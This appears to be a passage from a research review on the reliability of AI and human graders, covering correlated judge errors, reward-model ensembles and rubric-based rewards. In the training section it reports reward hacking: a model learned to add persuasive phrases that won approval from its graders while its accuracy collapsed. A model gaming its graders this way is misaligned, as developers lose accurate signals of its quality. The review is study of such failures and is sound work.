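With enough trusted verdicts, one can calculate how many independent graders a panel is worth. Let $\varphi$ be the mean correlation between two graders' errors, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one grader's error. The variance of the average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)\varphi\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

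and $k_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of graders. As the panel grows, it approaches $1/\varphi$ and never exceeds it. With an error correlation of 0.2, no panel is worth more than five independent graders.

The formula looks like Spearman–Brown, but it uses a different correlation. Spearman–Brown uses reliability, the correlation between graders' scores. High reliability is good if it arises because the graders all respond to quality, whereas a high $\varphi$ means that they make errors on the same answers.

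### Measurements on language models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The main tasks were language inference, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had 1,000 items, and the majority vote of 100 human annotators was used as the correct answer. On the main dataset, MNLI, the mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6.

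| Task | Effective number of models (of nine) | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does the sentence follow? | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI: the same, with other texts | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI: which explanation is more plausible? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench: which answer is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Comparing panels with the best model is somewhat unfair, since a developer needs trusted answers to find out which model is best. On MNLI, the nine models had an average accuracy of 67.5%, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points. The gain would be far larger if the models made independent mistakes. Kohli simulated nine such graders with the same error rates, allowing for some items being harder than others, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

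Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seem. All nine models agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on more than 99.9%.

Choosing models from different developers made little difference. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from two developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, or estimating the models' error patterns statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

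Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation between the errors of weaker models. They made ten graders by giving five small open models two prompts each, and had them pick the better of two answers. On 1,133 pairs, the mean error correlation was 0.206, which made the ten graders equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

Three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an error correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.41 independent graders. Yet their majority vote was right on 93.3% of 400 pairs, while that of the ten small graders was right on 60.3% of the same pairs, counting ties as wrong. The effective number compares a panel with one of its own members, so it does not show which of two panels is more accurate. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote either.

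Neither study had models judge decisions. The closest task was choosing the better of two answers, where the correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6. Models' errors in judging decisions could be more strongly correlated, since a polished but unsound recommendation may mislead many of them. Nobody seems to have measured this.

### Repeated samples, different models and different people

"Averaging" can mean asking one model several times, asking several models, or asking several people. Each removes a different kind of error.

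Asking one model several times removes only sampling noise, the variation from a model choosing its words partly at random. If a model misreads a criterion, it will usually misread it every time, so high agreement between its verdicts is almost no evidence of accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models repeatedly which of two answers was better, on a test designed to mislead graders. For Qwen3 models, the error correlation between repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97, making five verdicts equivalent to less than 1.05 independent ones. For MiniMax models it was 0.66 to 0.71, making five verdicts equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.4. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one verdict and 48.2% with five.

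Asking several models also removes mistakes that only one model makes. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), a panel of four models from 4 to 32 billion parameters helped select which AI agent should do a task. With the full panel, the agents completed 67.3% of search tasks and 61.1% of coding tasks. With a single model in its place, they completed at most 66.4% and 60.5%. These gains are small, but the best single model differed between the two kinds of task, so a panel can be useful to a developer who doesn't know which model to trust.

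Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 5.79 independent graders on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable: it draws ten labels per item at random from the 100 available, rather than using the same ten people for every item. A habit that a few annotators apply consistently therefore has no effect on it. Kohli also used the majority label of the same annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

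The human figures are therefore probably too high, and the gap between people and models too large. Physicians share training and guidelines, and outcome bias affects them too. No study discussed here measured how correlated physicians' errors are, judged against carefully established verdicts about decisions, so a reliability of 0.81 for seven physicians is the best case.

### Training against a panel

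In 2023, researchers began to combine reward models to stop training from exploiting the errors of any single one. Afrin and Shihab describe this work, including a study by Coste and colleagues that found less exploitation when reward models were combined. Methods included averaging the scores, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that the benefit of combining reward models depended on how much the models differed. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate initial training runs than when they differed only in later fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but neither stopped exploitation of the reward, because in some cases all the reward models made similar errors.

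According to Afrin and Shihab, when the highest-scoring of many answers is selected, the amount by which its score overstates its quality can grow in proportion to the standard deviation of the panel's error. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, averaging nine graders reduces that standard deviation by 32% compared with one grader, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by 37%.

They also tested selection on school mathematics problems, choosing one of 32 answers that a small model wrote for each problem. Choosing by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of problems, about 3 percentage points more than using one reward model did on average. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for more than a third of the problems. None of the five other methods they tried, including using the lowest score and weighting reward models by their error correlations,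 was reliably better than the plain average.

In actual training, a panel can make the reward smoother, but the reward can still stop tracking accuracy. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. The reward was the probability that a grader would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model graded its own solutions, accuracy rose above 90%, then fell sharply in a longer run while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

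The researchers then averaged the rewards from four graders, which were the model being trained and three models from other developers. Accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found ways of writing that most of the graders accepted. Accuracy stayed stable when the grader saw the correct answers for 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it saw them for 1%. Decisions rarely have known correct answers, but experts could settle the verdict on a small share of cases in advance. Nobody has tested whether that would work as well.

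Graders on a panel can also share a mistake that averaging doesn't remove, even when the model does nothing to exploit them. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used GRPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Language models judged which answers were correct. When set to be strict, these graders tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

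Four graders from four developers shared this doubt, so Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of five graders. The panel still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers of this kind. After training, one model refused to name 85% of the former capitals it could name before, and the other refused to name 95%. None of these capitals had appeared in training. Single graders had caused losses of 53 to 98%, so the panel was no safer than a typical member.

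The twelve verdicts were the cause. In a separate test with more lenient grading, Yue and Vance changed only those verdicts by hand. The larger model refused 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. A developer would not have noticed this from accuracy or the overall share of refusals.

The same could happen with medical advice. If every grader on a panel rejects "see a doctor tomorrow" for one kind of patient, even when that advice is right, a model trained on a few such verdicts could learn to send all similar patients to the emergency department.

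### More graders or more cases

Suppose a developer can afford $N$ verdicts for training a reward model. Collecting $k$ verdicts per answer leaves $N/k$ answers. The reward model has to learn how much a feature, such as mentioning the warning signs, raises the average grade. If that feature explains only a small part of the differences between answers, the variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to the variance of an answer's average grade divided by the number of answers:

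$$\frac{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}{N/k} = \frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{N}$$

For a fixed total number of verdicts, the variance is smallest with one grader per answer ($k = 1$). With a reliability of 0.38, it is 1.76 times as large with three graders per answer and 2.52 times as large with five. A second verdict on the same answer only reduces the grading error, while a verdict on a new answer also averages out the other differences between answers. If the reward model accounts for nearly all of those differences, a second verdict on the same answer is about as useful as a verdict on a new one.

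New cases aren't always cheap, since someone may have to write a rubric for each. If obtaining a case costs as much as $c$ verdicts, the best number of graders is approximately

$$k = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With a reliability of 0.38, this gives one grader per case when a case costs as much as one verdict, and four when it costs as much as ten. The choice matters most when grades are scarce. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests that with hundreds of thousands of grades, losing more than half would make little difference.

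If one physician grades every answer, the reward model learns that physician's habits. Dividing the answers among many physicians, with each answer still graded once, mostly averages out their individual habits without requiring more grades. Differences in leniency between physicians then add some noise, but in HealthBench those differences were small.

Adding graders is worth the money when a developer tests finished systems, because a grader may consistently favour one system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculated how reliably language-model graders rank chatbots on standard benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, two graders judging 30 questions each, or 60 verdicts in total, would be as reliable as one grader judging 153 questions. A single grader from the pool of nine would not have reached a reliability of 0.8 on any of the four benchmarks, however many questions it judged. That pool included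 three graders that nobody would choose in practice. With only the six current graders, the highest reliability a single grader could reach was between 0.80 and 0.93.

But the extra verdicts do not count as extra cases. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers with ten verdicts each and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better. On one part of the benchmark, the difference was significant in 79% of the draws when they treated the 1,000 verdicts as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

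For direct grading, the same trade-off applies to each training step, but with the lower reliability of 0.27. If writing an answer takes about as much compute as grading it, two graders are slightly better than one. If writing takes four times as much, three graders are best. These figures assume independent errors, so they overstate the benefit of adding language-model graders. They also leave out how GRPO scales rewards.

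Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the benefit of averaging. Suppose all eight answers in a group meet a criterion and each grader wrongly fails 9% of good answers. With three graders, a single mistaken "not met" lowers an answer's average from 1 to 0.67 instead of to 0. But if that is the group's only mistake, the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the answer's advantage is −2.65, the same as with one grader. Mistakes also affect more groups, because 24 verdicts could be wrong instead of eight. The share of groups with at least one mistake rises from 53% to 90%.

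A majority vote of the three graders would cut this to 17% of groups if their mistakes were independent. Another solution is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Rentschler and Roberts do. A single mistake then gives an advantage of −0.88 with one grader and −0.29 when three graders' scores are averaged.

Adding graders also makes each training step more expensive. With five graders, Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics would require 560 to 1,600 verdicts per prompt. At Kohli's error correlation, those five graders are equivalent to only 1.96 independent ones. A developer might do better to spend the money on one stronger grader. Using a stronger grader greatly reduced exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, though no study has compared the two options at equal cost.

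## Splitting the judgment into criteria

Developers have two reasons to split a judgment into criteria. Graders may agree more about a narrow criterion than about overall quality. The sum of scores on several criteria may also be more reliable than one overall score, even if graders agree no more on each criterion, because mistakes on different criteria partly cancel. In experiments, agreement improves mainly on criteria about facts and content, and much less on criteria that call for judgment. The sum is more reliable only if the criteria measure related things and the grader's overall impression doesn't affect every verdict.

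### Do graders agree more on narrow questions?

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how Google researchers broke broad ratings of health answers into many specific yes-or-no questions. They compared these questions with Likert scales, on which graders choose a point between, for example, "disagree" and "agree". Experts and non-experts graded answers about conditions such as diabetes and obesity. Graders agreed with each other significantly more when using the yes-or-no questions, as measured by intraclass correlation.

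The list of questions was too long for people to work through, so the team had Google's Gemini model remove the questions that didn't apply to each answer. Gemini judged relevance correctly only 77% of the time, but the shorter list kept the gain in agreement. It also cut grading time by more than half, which made grading faster than with the Likert scales.

This is good evidence that the yes-or-no format as a whole works better. But the questions became narrower and more numerous at the same time, so either change could explain the higher reliability.

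*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) changed only how much text the graders judged at once. Six physicians rated 300 answers to 100 questions from real patients. A physician, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had each answered every question. Three physicians rated each answer as a whole and also sentence by sentence, for up to six sentences. The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa, a version of kappa that assumes all verdicts are equally likely by chance. The ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentence ratings.

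| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Splitting the answer raised agreement on correctness but lowered it sharply on relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge, but has to read the whole answer to judge whether it addresses the question. Agreement on risks was low either way, because graders have to notice what an answer leaves out.

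The gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks. Average correctness scores in the sentence ratings were 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1, so nearly everything passed. With two possible verdicts, a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 means graders agreed on 94% of cases. Two graders who each passed 97% of cases at random would agree about as often.

Rating single sentences also changed which answers looked best. The physician-written answers scored 0.78 for correctness when graders rated them whole and 0.99 when graders rated them by sentence. These answers were shorter than the models', and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders mistook length for correctness. If so, splitting the answers removed an error that graders shared and that agreement statistics would not have revealed. But graders may also have marked the short answers down for omissions, which ratings of single sentences can't capture.

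HealthBench offers a different test because its criteria vary in how much judgment they require. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (asking for a value judgment). Physicians disagreed somewhat more on normative criteria, but the share of normative content, the criterion's length and the answer's length together explained only 1.2% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

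HealthBench's physicians graded only individual criteria, so this result does not show whether narrow criteria are better than an overall rating. Most of the criteria were also normative, which left few others for comparison, and the three models agreed only moderately on the classification. Still, the result suggests that rewording such criteria would do little to reduce disagreement.

### Two clinicians write two rubrics

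Graders can agree closely when they apply a detailed rubric and still disagree about what belongs in it. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) measured this second kind of disagreement in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. For each of 823 medical visits, two clinicians each independently wrote a rubric for the notes an AI system should produce. The same language model then ranked ten AI-written notes about the visit, once with each rubric.

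In the three latest versions of the AI system, the rankings from the two rubrics had a median Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.43. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means the two rubrics put 70% of pairs of notes in the same order.

The model that applied the rubrics is unlikely to have caused this disagreement, because the median change was zero when it scored a note again with the same rubric. Careless rubric writing is also an unlikely cause. Each clinician had picked the best and the worst of several notes, and Shah and colleagues accepted a rubric only if it scored the best note above the worst in all three scoring runs. About half of the rubrics passed. Every rubric also had to include one criterion on completeness and one on avoiding repetition, which probably made the rubrics more alike.

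Tau was 0.47 to 0.57 for four earlier versions of the system. Shah and colleagues attribute the decline to better notes, because ten notes are harder to rank when they are all good.

The company that makes the AI system funded the study, which looks at how accurately notes record a visit, not whether the clinician decided well. Rubrics for decisions could differ more from writer to writer, because each writer must also decide how to weigh risks.

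### How reliable is a sum of criteria?

Suppose a rubric has $m$ equally weighted criteria, each with reliability $\rho$. Let $t$ be the average correlation between the true scores on two criteria, where a true score is the part of the score that graders share. Let $h$ be the average correlation between one grader's errors on two criteria. Adding up the variances and covariances gives the reliability of the sum:

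$$R = \frac{\rho\,[1+(m-1)t]}{\rho\,[1+(m-1)t] + (1-\rho)\,[1+(m-1)h]}$$

The table applies this formula to six criteria with a reliability of 0.30 each. The values are arithmetic, not measurements.

| | Errors unrelated ($h=0$) | Errors correlated at 0.15 | Errors correlated at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores unrelated ($t=0$) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| True scores correlated at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.375 |
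| True scores identical ($t=1$) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

When true scores correlate at 0.5 and errors are unrelated, summing the scores on six criteria raises reliability from 0.30 to 0.60. The true scores tend to rise and fall together, so they accumulate in the sum, while the errors partly cancel. If the true scores are unrelated, they cancel as much as the errors do, and reliability doesn't improve. If the true scores are identical and the errors unrelated, the formula reduces to Spearman–Brown, as if six graders had judged one criterion.

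Errors correlate across criteria when a grader's overall impression influences every verdict. A grader who likes the tone of a reply about chest pain may pass it on information, values and reasoning without looking closely at any of them. If this makes errors correlate at 0.30, the reliability of the sum falls from 0.60 to 0.375. An overall verdict with HealthBench's kappa of 0.38 would be about as reliable.

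A sum of equally weighted criteria is more reliable than one of them alone only if $t$ is greater than $h$. This condition may not hold when criteria conflict. Complete answers, for example, tend to be less concise, so $t$ can be negative for completeness and concision, and the sum of the two scores is then less reliable than either score alone.

Unequal weights also reduce the gain. With the chest-pain weights of 1, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 1, two criteria dominate the sum. If errors are unrelated, the sum's reliability is 0.54, compared with 0.60 under equal weights. If errors correlate at 0.30, the reliability with the chest-pain weights is 0.37.

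### Separate graders for separate criteria

The halo effect is the influence of a rater's overall impression on their ratings of individual qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies from 1920 and 1981 of this effect in human ratings as a reason to have language models judge one criterion at a time.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this remedy by having twelve language models score practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five separate skills. Models that scored all five skills in one response showed a halo effect, as human graders do. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in models than in trained people. Asking for each skill's score in a separate request halved the halo effect. In the worked example, halving the error correlation from 0.30 to 0.15 would raise the reliability of the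 sum from 0.375 to 0.46.

Separate requests probably don't remove the effect, because each one still includes the whole essay, which may bias every verdict in the same way. Giving each criterion to a different person should work better, since one person's impression can then affect only one verdict. If this makes the errors independent, six people who each judge one criterion produce a sum with a reliability of 0.60. Two people who each judge all six criteria give twice as many verdicts, but their average has a reliability of only 0.55.

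The drawback is that six people have to read the answer instead of two. For physicians, the extra reading could take more time than the additional verdicts. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians took 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate it sentence by sentence.

Using a different language model for each criterion may help less. If all the models overrate polished prose, their errors will still be correlated across criteria.

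Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a related method for organisations, the mediating assessments protocol. Before a big decision such as an acquisition, the organisation lists the aspects that matter. People assess each aspect separately, on its own facts, and only then form an overall view, using judgment rather than adding up the assessments. A grader following the protocol would record a verdict on each criterion before giving an overall score. This should limit the halo effect on the separate verdicts, but the overall score could still reflect the grader's general impression. None of the experiments discussed here tested the protocol on grading AI answers.

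### What internal consistency measures

With only one grader, developers sometimes estimate reliability from how well the criteria agree with each other. For yes-or-no verdicts the usual statistic is KR-20, a form of Cronbach's alpha:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{m}{m-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that pass criterion $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. It is high when answers that pass one criterion tend to pass the others. That can happen because the criteria measure related things or because the grader has a halo effect, and the formula cannot distinguish between them.

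In the worked example with true scores correlated at 0.5, a halo effect that makes errors correlate at 0.30 lowers the reliability of the sum from 0.60 to 0.375 but raises internal consistency from 0.51 to 0.77. A developer who relied on internal consistency would wrongly conclude that the grader had improved.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports an experiment with short science answers, each constructed to contain some of the ten elements on a checklist, so the right verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judged which elements were present and gave usable verdicts on 180 answers. KR-20, a reliability statistic, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the known correct verdicts, so it did not reveal the model's mistakes.

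Nearly all of its mistakes were lenient. It passed 10.4% of the elements that were absent and failed 0.1% of those that were present, so its $J$ was about 0.90. Independent mistakes at these rates would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470 on average, but its mistakes clustered within questions and answers, which raised KR-20 to 0.522.

The choice of answers affected KR-20 far more than the model's mistakes did. In a simulation with the same overall error rate, KR-20 was 0.01 when all the answers were about equally good and 0.68 when their quality varied widely. KR-20 therefore depends more on the answers and the checklist than on the grader.

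Error rates against known verdicts are more useful, especially when developers calculate them for each criterion. In this experiment, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, so a developer would know which items to rewrite. The task was easy because the elements appeared in the answers word for word, so a realistic rubric would probably produce more mistakes.

### Weighting criteria by item response theory

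A weighted sum treats every verdict on a criterion as equally informative, whether or not the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the criteria like questions in an exam. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, assumes that each answer has a single underlying quality $z$ and meets criterion $j$ with probability

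$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing. The discrimination $a_j$ is how steeply that chance rises with quality. A small neural network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it is updated on new verdicts during training.

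The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, combined with a prior assumption that most answers are near the average:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \log P(\text{verdict}_j \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the assumed variance of quality. As an invented example, take only the information and reasoning criteria of the chest-pain rubric, which have equal weights. Suppose both have a difficulty of 0, information has a discrimination of 2, reasoning has a discrimination of 0.5, and $\sigma^2$ is 1. If one reply passes only on information and another only on reasoning, a weighted sum gives them the same score, while Rubric Response Theory gives the first about +0.36 and the second about −0.36.

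Yazdani and colleagues compared this reward with the weighted sum on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether responses met the criteria. Qwen3.5-4B met 75.1% of the criteria on average when trained with the new reward, and 73.4% when trained with the weighted sum. The new reward did 0.2 points worse than the weighted sum with a smaller Qwen model and 0.1 points better with Llama 3.1 8B. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain may be partly luck.

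The evidence that the method saves time is more convincing. It can choose which criteria to judge next by estimating how informative each verdict would be about the current answers. With half of the criteria judged, Qwen3.5-4B scored within 0.1 points of its score with the weighted sum of all of them. Judging only half cut the time per training step by 24 to 29% on the medical and science prompts.

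How well the reward handles grading errors depends on where they occur. Yazdani and colleagues added errors to the verdicts and checked how closely the resulting GRPO advantages matched those from clean verdicts. Their method did better than a plain count of criteria met when the errors were concentrated in some criteria. The plain count did slightly better when errors were equally likely on all criteria or when graders were too lenient towards long answers.

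The weakness with long answers makes sense because the method assumes that verdicts on different criteria are independent once quality is known. A halo effect, such as when a grader passes a polished answer on everything, violates this assumption, and the method then counts the consistent passes as strong evidence of quality. Yazdani and colleagues found that their estimate of quality explained 73 to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria, but that estimate could itself include a halo effect.

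The method can also reduce the influence of criteria that are hard to judge. Random grading errors weaken the link between quality and the verdict, which lowers a criterion's discrimination. A reasoning criterion with noisy grades would then count for less, however important it is to the decision. A criterion unrelated to the others, such as whether an answer respects the patient's values, would also count for less.

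### Rubrics compared with overall scores in training

Training experiments show that giving graders a rubric clearly helps, but much of the benefit doesn't come from adding up criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with several rewards and tested each resulting model on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Each reward below is a single rating from 1 to 10.

| What the grader saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
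|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the main comparison, a rating guided by a rubric improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to a rating without one, and it did better overall than the weighted sum of separate verdicts. If the rubric helped mainly because random errors in separate verdicts cancel, the weighted sum should have done better. The rubric seems to help mostly by telling the grader what to look for, though the hand-set weights may have worsened the weighted sum's results.

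HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which favours models trained on rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning what this grader scores highly. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't have this problem, the relative gain over an unguided rating was at most 7%.

The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. A generic rubric for all prompts, with criteria such as "concise" and "correct", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The score was 37.2% with all the criteria and their importance labels, and it fell to 34.9% when only the essential criteria were kept. Keeping all the criteria but removing the labels raised it to 38.8%, although a difference this small could be chance.

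### When agreement costs validity

Selecting criteria for grader agreement tends to remove those that require judgment. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 criteria, written by AI researchers, to research reports by three AI systems. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on 14 to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. A developer who removed the most disputed criteria would mostly keep those that a long, thorough report can meet without critical analysis.

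In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians rating whole answers agreed least about whether an answer communicated risks. The answers also did worst on this criterion, with GPT-4 scoring between 0.20 and 0.31 out of 1. Dropping the criterion would have made the grades more consistent, but the grades would no longer have covered what the answers most needed to improve.

An invented example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the quality of a decision depends equally on two unrelated things: whether the answer contains the right facts and whether it weighs them well. Suppose also that graders score the facts with a reliability of 0.80 and the weighing with a reliability of 0.30, and that all their errors are independent.

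| Rubric | Graders | Reliability | Correlation with decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Facts and weighing | 1 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Facts only | 5 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Facts and weighing | 5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

With one grader, leaving weighing out of the rubric nearly doubles reliability and hardly changes the correlation with quality, because the verdicts on weighing are noisy. With five graders, leaving it out lowers that correlation a lot. The facts-only rubric can never correlate with quality above 0.71, however many graders use it.

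These correlations understate the harm in training. The facts-only rubric doesn't reward a model for weighing the facts well, whereas even a noisy criterion rewards good judgment on average. A model trained on the facts-only rubric can also raise its reward by listing more facts, as models did when their rubrics left something out.

It would be better to keep the disputed criterion and collect more verdicts on it. In the example, three graders on each of the two criteria give a correlation with quality of 0.84. With the same six verdicts, one grader on the facts and five on the weighing give 0.86. Both figures assume that graders make errors independently, so the gain would be smaller with language models, which often make the same mistakes.
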